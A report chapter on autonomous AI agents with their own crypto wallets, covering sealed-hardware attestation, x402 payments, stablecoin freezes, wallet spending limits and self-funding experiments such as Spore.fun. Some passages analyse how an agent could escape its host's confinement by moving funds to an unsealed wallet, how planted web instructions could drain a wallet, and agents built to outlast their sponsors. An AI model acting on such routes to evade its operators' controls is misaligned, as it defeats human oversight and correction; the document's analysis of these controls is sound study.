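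Outsiders could check much of this, but not all. Phala showed how to recompute one of the registers from three logged entries and match the value in the quote. One entry was the hash of a file defining which package to run. The team couldn't publish that file because it also held passwords for outside services. Phala therefore used a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic way to prove a fact about data without revealing the data, to show that the file named the published package. The proof covered only that line, so outsiders had to trust the rest of the file, including the program's start-up settings.

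The operating system was another weak spot. Phala acknowledged that others couldn't yet rebuild it bit for bit from its source. Two of the three registers that Phala assigns to the operating system's startup still hold their initial value, all zeros, in the decoded quote. Phala doesn't explain what else verified those layers.

An hour and a half after the launch, someone created a token called TEE. Phala's timeline lists it as reaching a value of $45 million at a time before the token existed, so the entry must have the wrong time or date. Nous Research denied any affiliation with a token. Phala went further and wrote that the attestation data make it easy to verify that no link exists. That claim is too strong, because attestation can show that the agent's program didn't create or control the token, but not what the people who built the agent did with their own wallets.

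Little is documented about tee_hee_he after its first week. *TEE.CEO*, a project from a November 2024 hackathon in Bangkok, describes one of its agents as running in Intel's TDX "alongside tee_hee_he", which suggests that tee_hee_he was still running then. These sources do not record what later happened to its account and wallet. Grigor and colleagues, writing a year later, call the experiment a prototype "limited in scope". Hu and colleagues credit it with economic self-sustainability, but the makers' own description mentions no income and no payment by the agent for its server or model, so the experiment is better evidence about control than about self-financing.

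### Networks that rent sealed machines

Nous Research argued that only sealed hardware can give an agent exclusive ownership of an account. *Key Management for Autonomous AI Agents with Crypto Wallets*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, outlines three other ways to protect an agent's key on somebody else's server. Several servers can each run the agent, hold one share of the key and sign only when they agree on a payment. Or the server can prove mathematically that it ran the right program, and the owner's phone checks the proof before signing. The third method scrambles the program so thoroughly that nobody can extract a key hidden in it.

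The post describes the third method as impractical for many applications and the second as very hard to use with leading AI models. Splitting the key is feasible now, but it requires paying for several copies of the agent, and copies of a model that picks words partly at random may disagree on what to buy. It also suits wallets better than social media accounts, because servers can jointly sign a payment without assembling the key, while logging in to X normally requires the whole password. These drawbacks help explain why companies that host agents have mostly chosen TEEs.

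Phala sells this kind of hosting to agent developers, who package an agent and deploy it to Phala's cloud. Phala's *Build Safe, Private & Autonomous AI Agents* advertises keys that even the developer can't see, and graphics processors with their own sealed areas, so the model can run inside them too. The dstack code repository lists an audit by the security firm zkSecurity. Phala has also adapted dstack to Google Cloud and Amazon's AWS, using the same method to deliver keys on all three clouds.

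The three don't offer the same protection, however. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a 2026 essay by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, explains that AWS's version, Nitro, doesn't encrypt memory and offers no defence against an Amazon insider with physical access. An agent that moves from Phala to AWS therefore has to trust Amazon much more. Ritual uses Phala, but the essay still warns of dependence on a single vendor and limited capacity as demand from agents grows.

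Oasis runs the agent in a TEE with its ROFL product and stores the agent's key on Sapphire, a blockchain whose contracts can keep data secret. Oasis's *The Future of Crypto x AI* says that if a contract on Sapphire generates the account, only the code in the TEE can use it. Oasis's standard for trusting any agent requires open-source code, an audit, a build that others can reproduce, a decentralised key service, and a TEE that periodically repeats its attestation on a blockchain. The agent tee_hee_he would have failed that standard because outsiders couldn't fully reproduce its operating system. When Oasis published *The Agentic Web* after the tee_hee_he experiment, it still had full support for TDX only on a test network.

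Secret Network has run a blockchain with private contracts since 2020. It now offers SecretVM, a service that provides sealed virtual machines in which an agent can generate its own keys. Autonomys' *An AI Agent That Manages Its Own Compute and Remembers Itself* describes a working example, the Funding Agent, which moves money from its wallet to its hosting account when the account's credit runs low.

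Eigen's published examples are mainly demonstrations. EigenCloud's *Five AI Agents That Can Prove They're Honest* describes Swarm Mind, in which three agents analyse NASA data on subjects such as solar flares and Martian weather. Each runs in its own TEE and signs its findings, so a reader can trace every claim in the joint report to the agent that made it. Eigen Labs has also launched Darkbloom, which runs AI models on people's Macs. The Ritual engineer's essay describes its protection as weaker because it relies on Apple's operating system to isolate the model and lacks encrypted memory.

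Phala, Oasis, Secret Network and EigenCloud describe what their services can do without saying how many agents use them. Phala displays the logos of projects such as ElizaOS and NEAR, but these are little evidence of how many agents are running or how much money those agents hold.

### How sealing confines an agent

On an ordinary server, an agent that can read its own private key could rent another server from any company, copy itself there and keep using the same wallet. An attested-only host prevents the server's owner from stealing the key, but it also prevents the agent from using the key on a machine of its choice.

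Suppose an agent has $5,000 in its wallet when its machine fails. Many companies rent out ordinary servers for a few dollars, but a copy of the agent on one couldn't produce a valid attestation quote, so the key service would refuse it. The $5,000 would stay out of reach until a copy started on an approved host. In dstack, the agent's contract can limit which code is approved and which individual machines may run it. A second contract, which covers the whole key service, determines whether an application gets its secrets at all. Whoever controls that contract can cut off an agent without touching its machine.

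Sealing also limits how an agent can change. At the highest level of Qu and colleagues' scheme, an agent revises its own code. In an attested-only host, changing even one character of the code changes its hash, so an agent that rewrites its program loses its keys unless the approvers accept the new version. The agent can still change its notes, plans and other stored data, which aren't part of the measured package. New notes can alter a language-model agent's behaviour as much as new code can.

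An agent whose key is confined to the host may still be able to move its money out. If it can pay anyone, it could send its whole balance to a new wallet whose key is on an ordinary server. It would lose its attested identity and any accounts tied to it, and customers who relied on the attestation would have no reason to trust its successor. To prevent such a transfer, the developer has to add spending rules, preferably in a contract outside the agent's own program.

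The published code determines how tightly the key is confined. The program behind tee_hee_he included an instruction to hand over the account after a week, and the hardware would have executed it as reliably as the rest of the code.

Portability makes an agent less dependent on one company, since approved copies on several hosts can keep it running if one host fails. But it also makes the agent easier to rob, because each extra machine that holds its key is another place the key can leak from. The essay on physical integrity distinguishes keeping secrets from producing correct results. Extra operators help with correctness, since one honest operator is enough to notice that another's results differ.

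### What attestation leaves open

A quote identifies the program that is running, but it doesn't show that the code is free of bugs or that the model's decisions are sensible. If the published code contains a bug, the TEE protects the bug from interference too. Alqithami warns that an agent can take technically valid but financially harmful actions because it has misunderstood a limit or the market has changed. Strangers can also mislead an agent inside a TEE through what it reads. Hu and colleagues interviewed a developer whose Spore.fun agent began treating somebody else's token as its own after a barrage of messages on X. Alqithami's most dangerous kind of failure is one in which the agent, its spending rules and its signing system all fail together. Putting all three in the same TEE increases the risk of this.

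The hash in a quote identifies only the finished package, so a developer could publish harmless source code while running something else. Reproducible builds solve this by letting anyone build an identical package from the source, but Zhou and colleagues concede that they often require special tools and a lot of extra work. The problem extends to the layers beneath the package. Google publishes the firmware that its sealed virtual machines load, but not the source code, so customers can confirm which firmware is running but can't audit it properly.

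Attestation can't keep a machine switched on, either. Grigor and colleagues explicitly exclude this from their system's guarantees and say the host may delay or withhold anything the agent produces. A host could let an agent make ten predictions and show the public only the ones that came true. It could also restart the agent from an old backup, so the agent has no record of a bill it paid yesterday and pays it again. Developers who use dstack can detect old backups with a counter that only goes up, but they have to build this check into their agent.

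Most agents call a model over the internet, and a quote from the agent's machine doesn't cover the model company's machines. The makers of tee_hee_he said they trusted OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many models, to run the model they had asked for. Grigor and colleagues tested a partial remedy they call Web Proofs, in which a notary certifies the record of an encrypted exchange with a website so that the host can't invent or alter the model's reply. Calls with Web Proofs typically took less than three times as long as ordinary calls, and the team used the method in VeriTrade, a trading agent that produces proofs for each decision. A Web Proof shows that the reply came from the model company's server, but the method assumes that the company is honest about which model wrote it.

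Running the model inside a TEE would let outsiders verify it, but developers can do this only with models whose weights they can get. Phala's agent page lists Claude and GPT among the models an agent can use, "provided they run inside the enclave". Anthropic doesn't release Claude's weights, and OpenAI doesn't release those of its strongest models, so in practice an agent on Phala has to call these models outside the enclave. A developer who wants outsiders to be able to verify the model must therefore use a weaker one.

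Updates can change an agent's verified code, a limit that is easy to overlook. Phala states that the code is fixed "unless the developer redeploys a new signed build". A developer at a hosting company told Hu and colleagues that customers can put updates under the control of a single key, several key holders or a DAO. With a single key, the developer can still empty the wallet through an update, and every attestation will be valid. To judge whether an agent is independent of its maker, a customer should look up who can approve new code, which takes less effort than checking the hardware and may reveal more.

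Finally, a standard quote from Intel's hardware doesn't show where the machine is or who has access to it. According to the essay on physical integrity, a person at home could load Google's published firmware on a suitable machine and get a quote that looks just like one from a Google data centre. This became a serious problem in autumn 2025, when researchers published attacks that let someone with physical access to a server forge attestations. A year earlier, Phala had written that even hackers with physical access couldn't tamper with tee_hee_he.

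Intel and AMD both responded that their products don't protect against physical attacks of this kind, and neither has offered a fix for existing chips. Intel has published a specification that lets a hosting company sign a statement that it has custody of a particular processor, but the tools for it weren't available at the time of the essay. Secret Network, Oasis, NEAR and Nillion announced a joint effort called Proof of Cloud, in which Phala also takes part. It relies on people to verify that a given provider controls a given machine. This human inspection, which has to be done machine by machine, was the only method in operation when the essay appeared.

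In the meantime, the networks have restricted who may run the machines. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* found that every network that published a response to the attacks either already had such controls or added them afterwards. None said that a valid attestation quote alone would be enough to join. On Secret Network, a machine in Microsoft's Azure cloud can join without manual approval because Microsoft's signature confirms its location. Any other machine must be on an approved list or be approved by a vote of the network's members.

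## Networks, wallets and payment services that control who may take part

Secret Network's members vote on who may add a machine to the network, but opening an account requires no vote. The account matters more for an agent, which needs one to send payments and rarely has a reason to run part of a network.

### Running a network and using it

A blockchain network is permissioned if somebody has to approve the machines that run it, its users, or both. The machines order and check transactions, while users hold accounts, make payments and call contracts. Ethereum requires no such approval, so anyone who deposits 32 ether can run a validator and anyone can generate a key to use the network.

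When only the machines that run the network need approval, an agent can join as easily as on Ethereum. But the operators are few and known by name, so they could agree to ignore an agent's transactions, or a court could order them to. When users also need approval, a company has to pass the identity checks and sign the contracts, and the agent acts under that company's name instead of opening its own account by picking a random number.

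There is little evidence of agents on the stricter networks. The best-known of these built for banks is Canton, which came from the software company Digital Asset. *Canton* (Bartholomew, 2026) describes it as a network for settlement, the step in which securities and cash change hands, and links it to institutions such as DTCC, Euroclear and JPMorgan. There is little public sign of agents with their own wallets on Canton, but agents may still work there out of sight. Gong expects that a bank might refuse to let an outside agent sign transactions but use agents to prepare instructions or watch for exceptions. The network would record the resulting payment like any other from that bank.

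Companies also back two newer chains. Stripe and the investment firm Paradigm back Tempo, and Circle, the issuer of USDC, owns Arc. Both chains are meant for stablecoin payments, which would suit agents, but that doesn't show that agents use them.

Base is the clearest case of a company-run chain with agents on it. The crypto exchange Coinbase launched it as a cheaper network on top of Ethereum and runs its sequencer, the machine that puts transactions in order. Anyone can open an account. If the sequencer left out an agent's payment, the agent could submit it through Ethereum instead, which takes longer and costs more. Base added a wallet feature in November 2026 that lets agents receive, transfer and spend funds, according to EconoTimes' *AI Agents Gain Wallet Access on Base* (2026).

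*AI Agents Can Already Pay in Crypto* (Daodu, 2026) reports that AI agents have also made 13 million stablecoin payments on the XRP Ledger, a chain closely associated with the company Ripple. A small number of busy programs could account for most of these payments.

The chains that agents are known to use let anyone open an account. Companies that provide services on top of these chains exercise most of the control over who may take part.

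### An x402 purchase, step by step

The protocol x402 takes its name from status code 402, "Payment Required", which the web's designers reserved decades ago and hardly anyone used. Coinbase describes it as a way for services to charge for each request without checkout pages or subscriptions. Suppose an agent wants a price feed that costs one cent in USDC on Base. Drawing on x402's *Facilitator*, a page of the protocol's documentation, the purchase runs as follows, with the parties that could refuse it at each step:

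1. The agent's program requests the data from the seller's server. The seller can turn it away before payment comes up, for example with a firewall that blocks automated visitors.
2. The server answers with status 402 and a list of the payment options it accepts, each with a price, a recipient, a network and a token. The seller chooses these, so an agent with USDC only on Solana can't buy from a seller that takes payment only on Base.
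3. The program picks an option, and the wallet signs an authorisation. Documentation from Fireblocks, a company that provides crypto wallets to businesses, shows what the usual form contains: payer, payee, amount, the times between which it is valid, and a number that works only once. A wallet company that holds the key can decline to sign.
4. The program repeats its request with the authorisation attached. The seller's server checks it or passes it to a facilitator, which can reject it.
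5. If the check succeeds, the server does the work but doesn't yet send the result.
6. The facilitator submits the authorisation to the blockchain, pays the gas and waits for confirmation. The chain's operators could leave the transaction out. The USDC contract will reject it if Circle has blocked either address.
7. The server sends the data and a receipt. If settlement failed, it sends another 402 with an error message, and the seller has worked for nothing.

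An unofficial copy of x402's *Exact Scheme*, the specification for fixed prices, lists seven checks for step 4. The verifier confirms that the signature is valid, the buyer has enough of the token, the authorised amount covers the price, the time window is open, the number is unused, and the token and chain are the agreed ones. Finally, it simulates the transfer to see whether it would succeed. The simulation can't guarantee payment, because the buyer might spend the money elsewhere while the server is working.

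The seller doesn't need to know who the buyer is. Cloudflare, which runs part of the web's infrastructure, notes that a buyer needs only a crypto wallet, with no account or password. But any of five parties could block a one-cent purchase: the seller, the wallet company, the facilitator, the chain's operators or the stablecoin's issuer. Anyone may implement the open protocol, but it doesn't oblige anyone to accept a payment.

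### What the facilitator controls

A facilitator doesn't hold the agent's money, and it can't redirect a payment because the signature covers the payee and the amount. But it can decline to process one. Coinbase's facilitator screens transactions and, according to Coinbase, declines those involving sanctioned or "high-risk" addresses. An agent could get a high-risk rating because of who paid it, even if it has done nothing wrong.

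Sellers can do without a facilitator, but they then have to connect to the blockchain, check signatures and pay gas themselves. On Solana, a dishonest buyer can also submit the same payment several times before the network confirms it. Solana's interface reports success for every copy, so a careless seller might hand over several items for one payment. x402's standard facilitator software prevents this by keeping a record of each payment for 120 seconds, and a seller that settles payments directly has to build an equivalent.

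Coinbase charges little for taking over this work. The first 1,000 on-chain transactions each month are free, and each further one costs a tenth of a cent. The agent in the earlier example, which needs 491 sales a day at 5.5 cents each to cover its costs, would make about 14,700 sales in a 30-day month and owe Coinbase about $13.70, or 1.7 percent of its revenue. On one-cent sales, the same fee would be a tenth of the price. Coinbase also offers batch settlement, which collects thousands of small payments in a single transaction and reduces the fee per sale to almost nothing.

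A seller needs a Coinbase account key to use the service. Once Coinbase's facilitator has settled a payment to the seller, Coinbase can list the seller in the Bazaar, its directory of x402 services. A seller that uses a different facilitator can still trade, but buyers who search the Bazaar may not find it.

The seller chooses the facilitator, so a selling agent that Coinbase turns away can switch to another facilitator or settle payments itself. A buying agent whose address fails Coinbase's screening must either find a seller that doesn't settle through Coinbase or pay from another address. Moving its money to a new address leaves a public trail that the screening may follow.

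### How Circle can freeze an agent's money

Most x402 sellers take USDC. Circle can block an address through the contract that records USDC balances, which no facilitator can do. A blocked address can neither send nor receive USDC, according to a 2024 copy of Circle's blocking policy. Circle can't block individual tokens, so a block freezes all the USDC at the address. If an agent kept its whole treasury in USDC at one address, a block would leave it unable to spend any of it, even though it still held the private key.

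The policy presents blocking as an exceptional step that Circle takes to counter a threat to the stablecoin network's security or to comply with the law or a legal order. Circle can lift a block after formal confirmation that the order no longer applies or that the security incident no longer requires blocking. Circle's *USDC Terms*, which cover holders outside the European Economic Area, are broader and let Circle block addresses that it determines, "in its sole discretion", may be associated with illegal activity or a breach of the terms.

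Critics have accused Circle of acting both too broadly and too slowly. CryptoSlate's *Circle’s USDC freeze powers face fresh scrutiny after blocked wallets* (2026) recounts the allegations of ZachXBT, an investigator who traces crypto thefts. In one sealed US civil case, Circle froze 16 business wallets belonging to exchanges, casinos and currency-trading services with no apparent connection. It later unfroze at least one. ZachXBT also says Circle reacted too slowly to 15 thefts and other illicit flows since 2022, involving more than $420 million. During the attack on the exchange Drift, more than $280 million in USDC moved in over 100 transactions within about six hours.

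The two complaints conflict, because freezing wallets faster would stop more thieves but leave less time to notice an innocent business on the list. A mistaken freeze is more dangerous to an agent than a late one. A business with a frozen wallet can hire a lawyer and keep paying its staff from a bank account, but an agent that pays for its server in USDC goes offline when the next bill is due, and it needs a person to argue its case.

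An agent can reduce the risk from a freeze by spreading its money over several addresses and holding some ether. Switching to another large stablecoin helps less, because the issuers of USDT and PYUSD can freeze balances too. Holding only ether avoids issuers, but then the agent's ability to pay next month's bills depends on the price of ether.

The terms also assume that a person or an institution is responsible for every balance. Anyone who holds USDC declares that they are at least 18 years old and not subject to sanctions. Only customers with a Circle account can redeem USDC for dollars directly with Circle, and opening an account involves an identity check. Other holders can sell USDC on an exchange, which usually checks identities too. An agent that earns and spends in USDC may never need dollars, but if a supplier accepts only bank transfers, the agent needs a person or a company to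 convert the money.

Circle also provides wallets to developers and monitors these wallets more closely. According to its documentation, Circle takes action on any wallet that sends money to, or receives money from, an address on the US sanctions list. Nobody can decline an incoming payment on a public blockchain, so a stranger could in principle trigger action against an agent's wallet by sending it a few cents from such an address.

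### Limits inside the wallet

Companies that run payment services set rules for all their users, while the limits on an agent's wallet are usually set by its operator, so that the agent can spend without risking the whole balance.

*Coinbase for Agents lets AI assistants trade crypto and move money* (Riley, 2026) describes a separate account for agents that Coinbase launched in June. A user links an existing Coinbase account, sets spending limits and connects an assistant such as Claude or ChatGPT. The agent can trade from the main account or from an isolated portfolio, where it can't see or touch the user's other holdings. It can also pay for x402 services. At launch, Coinbase promised finer rules, including a maximum trade size and restrictions on what the agent may deal with. According to EconoTimes, Binance Wallet lets owners cap an agent's spending and approve the destinations of its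 transfers.

The wallet company MetaMask published *Design server wallets for AI agents with ERC-8004* in October 2025 as a blueprint, not a finished product. In this design, the agent has an "agent key", which proves who is making a request. A separate "account key", which controls the money, stays inside a TEE. For every payment, the program in the TEE checks the agent's signature and applies the owner's rules. If the payment passes, the program signs it with the account key and returns only the signature to the agent.

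MetaMask suggests limiting how much an agent may spend per payment and per day, which contracts, tokens and networks it may use, and how often it may act. The trusted execution environment (TEE) can also simulate a transaction before signing it, or hold an unusual one until a human approves it.

A cap on each payment isn't enough to protect an agent's money. Suppose an agent has $5,000 and follows an instruction, planted on a web page, to pay a thief. If the only limit is $5 per payment, the thief can take everything in 1,000 payments, which a program can make within an hour or so. A daily cap of $50 would limit the loss to $150 if the owner notices after three days, but it would also stop the agent from paying $200 for a year of server space, even if that is the cheapest way to buy it.

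A list of approved recipients would stop the thief altogether, as long as it contains none of the thief's addresses. But if the hosting company changes its payment address, the agent can't pay its rent until somebody updates the list. Rules like these protect an agent only if it can't change them itself, because an agent that could update the list could also add the thief's address.

The separation of keys in MetaMask's design also has a weakness, because the agent key authorises more than payments. Its holder can request a copy of the account key or replace the agent key with a new one. The TEE applies the owner's rules to these requests too, but if the rules don't forbid copying the account key, a thief with the agent key, or an agent that has misread its instructions, could take the account key out of the TEE and spend without limit.

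MetaMask considered splitting the account key among several machines instead, but signing with five machines took four to five seconds, which was too slow for its purposes. Until the design is finished, MetaMask recommends a software kit that gives the agent's server direct access to the signer. Developers write the limits into the server's code, so anyone who breaks into the server can bypass them.

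Limits in a contract on the blockchain would still hold after such a break-in and are easy to inspect, but they are rigid, cost gas and may reveal a company's policies to competitors. Some rules also can't be written as code. A program can check whether a seller is on a list, but deciding whether that seller is a sensible choice for a particular purchase takes judgment. For such decisions, Gong suggests logs, thresholds for unusual behaviour and a human to consult.

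### A register that anyone can join

A seller dealing with an unfamiliar agent can't see what limits, if any, its owner has set. ERC-8004, an Ethereum standard, is meant to give agents a public record through three registries. The identity registry gives each agent a number and a link to a file that describes it, including what it does and where to reach it. The reputation registry collects feedback from clients. The validation registry records the results of checks on the agent's work, for example by someone who repeated it.

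MetaMask's design pairs the agent's signer with its entry in the identity registry, so the agent can prove to a stranger that it controls the entry. x402 helps an agent pay, and Gong treats the standard as a complement that helps the counterparty decide whether to deal with the agent.

Anyone who can pay the gas fee can register an agent without approval, so registration shows very little about an agent. An agent with a ruined reputation can register again under a new number, and an operator can create a hundred client accounts and use them to praise its own agent. Gong cites two studies of early use, which found that many entries were placeholders and that most of the useful information concerned a small minority of agents.

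The registry could still become part of a barrier if sellers began to insist on a good record. New agents would then struggle to make their first sale, as new sellers on any marketplace do. The threat of losing a long record might discipline an agent better than registration does, but the feedback would first have to be hard to fake.

### Sellers that turn agents away

Large companies have mostly chosen the simpler approach of blocking outside agents. On 8 September 2026, Meta launched Muse, an AI agent that can shop and book travel for its users, and Amazon blocked it two weeks later. Amazon complains that Meta gave it no notice and that Muse doesn't identify itself as an AI agent while browsing. Meta replies that Muse has no access to passwords or payment methods and that users approve every transaction. Daodu points out that these safeguards operate inside Muse, so Amazon can't check whether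 a particular customer approved a particular order. The bank JPMorgan Chase has barred outside agents from its customers' accounts for similar reasons.

United Airlines followed in November, announcing that it would restrict unauthorised personal agents on its website and app and through travel agencies (United, 2026). The airline worries about customers who share their passwords, and about agents that buy the wrong ticket or spend frequent-flyer miles by mistake. It also says that a human has to confirm at check-in that the bags contain no banned items such as explosives, a requirement that better security wouldn't remove. The announcement also praises United's app at some length, and the airline has a commercial reason to keep customers there, though this doesn't make the safety concerns false.

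OpenAI warns that some websites block agents by accident and that fraud systems may cancel agents' legitimate orders (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*). It has published a guide for businesses on letting its agents through and is working with several fraud-detection and payment companies on the problem.

These blocks come at the first step of a purchase, before anyone has quoted a price, so an agent can't get past them by having enough money. It can buy data, computing and other digital services from sellers that have decided to serve software, but it can't count on being able to buy something like a plane ticket.

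Proof, an identity-verification company in Boston, hopes its x401 protocol will persuade reluctant sellers to accept agents. The protocol lets a website require evidence of whom an agent represents, checked against a government identity document and a biometric signature, before approving a transaction. In October 2026, Circle and Proof said they would demonstrate identity and payment protocols working together at the trade fair Money20/20, according to PYMNTS's *Circle and Proof Help Businesses Trust AI Agent Transactions* (2026). If sellers widely adopted the combination, more of them might open their sites to agents. An agent that acts for nobody would have no document to show, so it would still be excluded unless a person let it use their identity.

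### Wallets that use a person's bank card

Card companies tie an agent's payments to a person. OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet, released on 13 November 2026, lets its agents buy things with a user's American Express, Mastercard or Visa card. It is available first through dots, OpenAI's personal agents, to adults in the United States who subscribe to ChatGPT Pro and have an eligible US card.

The user adds a card once. When the agent finds something to buy, the user reviews the items and the total, chooses the card and approves the purchase with a face or fingerprint scan. The card network then issues a payment token, a stand-in with its own number, security code and expiry date, so neither the agent nor the shop sees the real card details. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), businesses can accept these payments with their existing systems, whereas a shop must add software to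 take x402 payments.

The payment company Stripe offers a similar service through Link, its consumer wallet. Stripe's *Giving agents the ability to pay* describes a one-time card that the owner can restrict to a set amount, currency and merchant. The owner must approve each request before the agent receives the card. In June 2026 Quartz (2026) reported on an arrangement between Visa and OpenAI that lets users cap an agent's spending, limit the types of merchants the agent can pay and require their own approval for certain purchases.

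An agent that needs the user's fingerprint for every purchase is closer to an assistant than to a semi-wild agent. This requirement may be temporary. Steele (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*, quotes OpenAI as saying it expects users to eventually hand over purchases entirely, within limits on amounts, categories and time periods. Stripe plans something similar. The agent could then shop for weeks without asking for approval, as it can with a crypto wallet that has a spending cap.

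The card would still belong to a person, who pays the bill, but ChatGPT Wallet keeps the card's protection for eligible disputes, so a user who receives a defective product may recover the money. Blockchains have no such remedy, so a buyer who pays in USDC depends on the seller's goodwill for a refund.

### What the limits prevent and what they cost

The main argument for limits is that those set outside the model still work when a planted instruction or a misread price has fooled it. Gong therefore sees them as useful to the agents' owners too. Tighter limits let an owner safely delegate more tasks. No company would give an agent an unrestricted payment card, but many might let it buy a one-cent price feed from a seller on an approved list.

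Limits also help establish who is responsible after something goes wrong. The blockchain records that one address paid another, but not who instructed the agent or which rules applied at the time. Gong proposes that institutions keep evidence for each payment, including the agent's instructions, its budget, the seller's identity, the quote, the transaction and proof of delivery. No common format for this evidence exists yet. Identity checks and card approvals supply part of it but don't settle who is liable.

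However, agents depend on a few firms. Coinbase created x402 and Base, sells accounts for agents, and runs the public facilitator that Cloudflare uses in all its examples. If an agent with a Coinbase account buys on Base from a seller that uses Coinbase's facilitator, the purchase relies on Coinbase in three ways and on Circle in one. If Coinbase applied a mistaken risk rating across all its services, the agent would lose its wallet, many of its sellers and its usual network at once.

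The protocol does not require this. Other facilitators serve Solana, Polygon and Avalanche as well as Base, and sellers can settle payments themselves. The dependence comes from convenience and may ease as more companies enter the market. Circle is harder to avoid as long as sellers price in USDC.

How much these controls matter depends on whom the agent works for. An agent that does tasks for an owner loses little, because the owner can pass an identity check, use a card or complain to Coinbase. An agent meant to outlast its sponsor loses much more. Some people will consider that a good thing, because nobody can correct an agent that nobody answers for. But the objection about mistakes applies to both kinds of agent. An owner can raise a spending cap that is too low in a minute, while a business that Circle has blocked under a sealed court order may not even learn what the case is about.

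## Agents that pay their own running costs

Few agents have been built to keep running after a sponsor stops funding them, and most of what is known about them comes from their makers. The five most common examples are Truth Terminal, Spore.fun, the Funding Agent, Sovra and Automaton. No public source seems to compare income from customers with full costs for any of them. Both figures are available for two smaller experiments, each of which ran at a heavy loss.

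### Gifts to Truth Terminal

Truth Terminal came out of Infinite Backrooms, a project in which language models talk to one another. It posts absurd jokes on X. In October 2024 the Daily Dot found that the project had a wallet worth nearly $500,000. Most of the money was donated by people who traded memecoins, which are tokens based on a joke or a trend. The investor Marc Andreessen had sent $50,000 in bitcoin that July.

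Hu and Rong (2025) say in *Spore in the Wild* that Truth Terminal issued its own memecoin, GOAT, whose value peaked at $1 billion. If so, it raised capital as well as receiving gifts, but neither was payment for work.

Hu and Rong, who list Truth Terminal's successes at raising money, don't mention it paying for a server or a model.

Truth Terminal also had little protection from its owner. EigenCloud complains in *Sovra* (2026), its launch post for a later agent, that the owner could change Truth Terminal's prompts, held its access codes for outside services and had root access, meaning full control of the machine. EigenCloud was promoting a competitor, but the complaint fits what is known about 2024, when a person copied the model's posts into X by hand. Truth Terminal was still in the news in October 2025, when the BBC ran a feature, cited by Qu and colleagues, about the fight to make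 it a legal person.

### Spore.fun and the sale of tokens

Spore.fun connected the money to the bills. Marvin Tong and his team at the hosting company Phala launched it on 25 December 2024 as a "Hunger Games for AI agents", in which each agent had to raise its own money or shut down. Hu and Rong followed it for four months. They collected 17,214 posts by the original agent, traced transactions on the Solana blockchain and interviewed two of the developers. The design gave every agent the same life cycle:

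1. The agent starts inside one of Phala's TEEs with a file of settings, which the project calls its genome. The settings cover things like how often it posts and how its prompts are phrased.
2. It creates a token on Pump.fun, a Solana site where anyone can issue one, and advertises it on X.
3. Money from the token goes into the agent's treasury, which pays Phala for the sealed computing, including the model.
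4. If the token's "fully diluted valuation" reaches $500,000, the agent may reproduce. Its program sets up a wallet for the child, copies the genome with random changes and launches a token for the child.
5. An agent that misses the threshold within a set time, such as 14 days, is supposed to shut itself down. Whatever money it has left goes to a shared fund.

Fully diluted valuation is the current price of one token multiplied by all the tokens that will ever exist. With a billion tokens, a price of $0.0005 gives a valuation of $500,000. The agent itself has less money than this, only what buyers have paid into its treasury plus any tokens it kept.

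Reproduction initially worked as designed. The second generation had two agents, Adam and Eve, the third had six, the fourth had four and the fifth had one. By 18 May 2025 all 13 descendants were gone, but the original agent was still running, with a token valued at $1.1 million and $114,072 in its wallet.

Hu and Rong found that the agents' funding also worked as designed, but they don't report how large the bills were. Phala both created the experiment and hosted the agents, so it could have charged them less than other customers. Without the billing figures, nobody can tell how much of the agents' running costs the tokens covered.

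### Snipers, patches and what selection rewarded

The designers hadn't planned for snipers, which are traders or bots that watch for new tokens and buy them first. Pump.fun sets the price with a bonding curve, a formula that raises the price as more tokens sell, so the first buyer pays the least and can sell to those who come later. The wallets that funded each child's launch were public, so snipers watched them and bought up the early supply in the same block as the launch. This left little for ordinary buyers and no healthy market for the new agent. Hu and Rong write that this wiped out the first generation. They must mean that the launches failed, since the original agent survived.

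The developers hastily wrote a defence that spread the money over seven launches and kept the token that snipers had bought least. Ordinary buyers disliked this too and called it a "pre-announced rug", after the "rug pull", in which promoters abandon a token once they have sold it. For the third generation, the agent launched candidate tokens one after another, dropped any with suspicious early buying, and announced a token's address only when its buyers looked genuine.

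All this happened within three months. It is impressive as an experiment in evolution, but people wrote the defences, even though the project's rules limited humans to watching, trading tokens and trying to influence the agents from outside. Hu and Rong ask whether agents that need this much help are evolving in the wild at all.

Selection favored agents with a high token price, and price mostly followed attention. One developer recalled that speculators put large sums into Adam and Eve almost as soon as their tokens existed, before either agent had done much. An agent that wrote something useful would have scored the same as one that only amused people if their tokens had reached the same price.

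Adam and Eve started with identical genomes but soon diverged, because each agent's stored conversations influenced what it posted next. When a developer proposed letting the community contribute to their children's settings, Adam's posts rejected the idea and Eve's welcomed it. Tong turned the disagreement into two sets of rules, under which Adam's descendants would launch without protection from snipers, while Eve's would cap individual contributions and divide the treasury in fixed shares between the token's market, running costs and a payment to the parent. Hu and Rong caution that the split reflects chance and each agent's memory, not any real intent. Eve's rules look more like a budget, but the money still came from token buyers.

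The agents' independence was also limited. The developers could shut down any of them at will with a kill switch. X capped accounts at 2,400 posts a day and could suspend a bot it considered manipulative. Suspension would have cut an agent off from the people who bought its token.

### Donations to the Funding Agent

Secret Network's developers built the Funding Agent as a proof of concept. It has no token. It talks to visitors through a chat page and tells them that the computing for each conversation costs money, and that they can send USDC to its wallet on Base if they find it useful. When its hosting credit runs low, it tops the credit up from the wallet without a person scheduling the transfer. The wallet's key stays inside the sealed machine.

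These gifts are more like tips than Andreessen's bitcoin was, because the giver may have received a helpful answer. But visitors can chat without paying, so a popular agent whose users rarely give would run out of money faster than an unpopular one. If the agent charged a cent per answer through x402, it would have paying customers but probably far fewer visitors.

The agent saves its chat logs publicly on Autonomys's storage network, so that a replacement machine can read the history and carry on. Autonomys doesn't give totals for donations or costs. Anyone who gets the wallet address from the chat page can add up the donations and the transfers to the host, but the blockchain won't show whether a donor was a visitor or one of the developers. Autonomys also doesn't say who pays for the storage or whether the developers can still change the agent's code.

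### Sovra's cartoon auctions

Sovra, an AI cartoonist that Eigen Labs launched in February 2026, earns money through sales. It mocks large technology companies on X. Its program looks for trending topics, drafts several ideas and generates pictures with Google's Gemini. A separate model checks the result and can reject it before it is posted.

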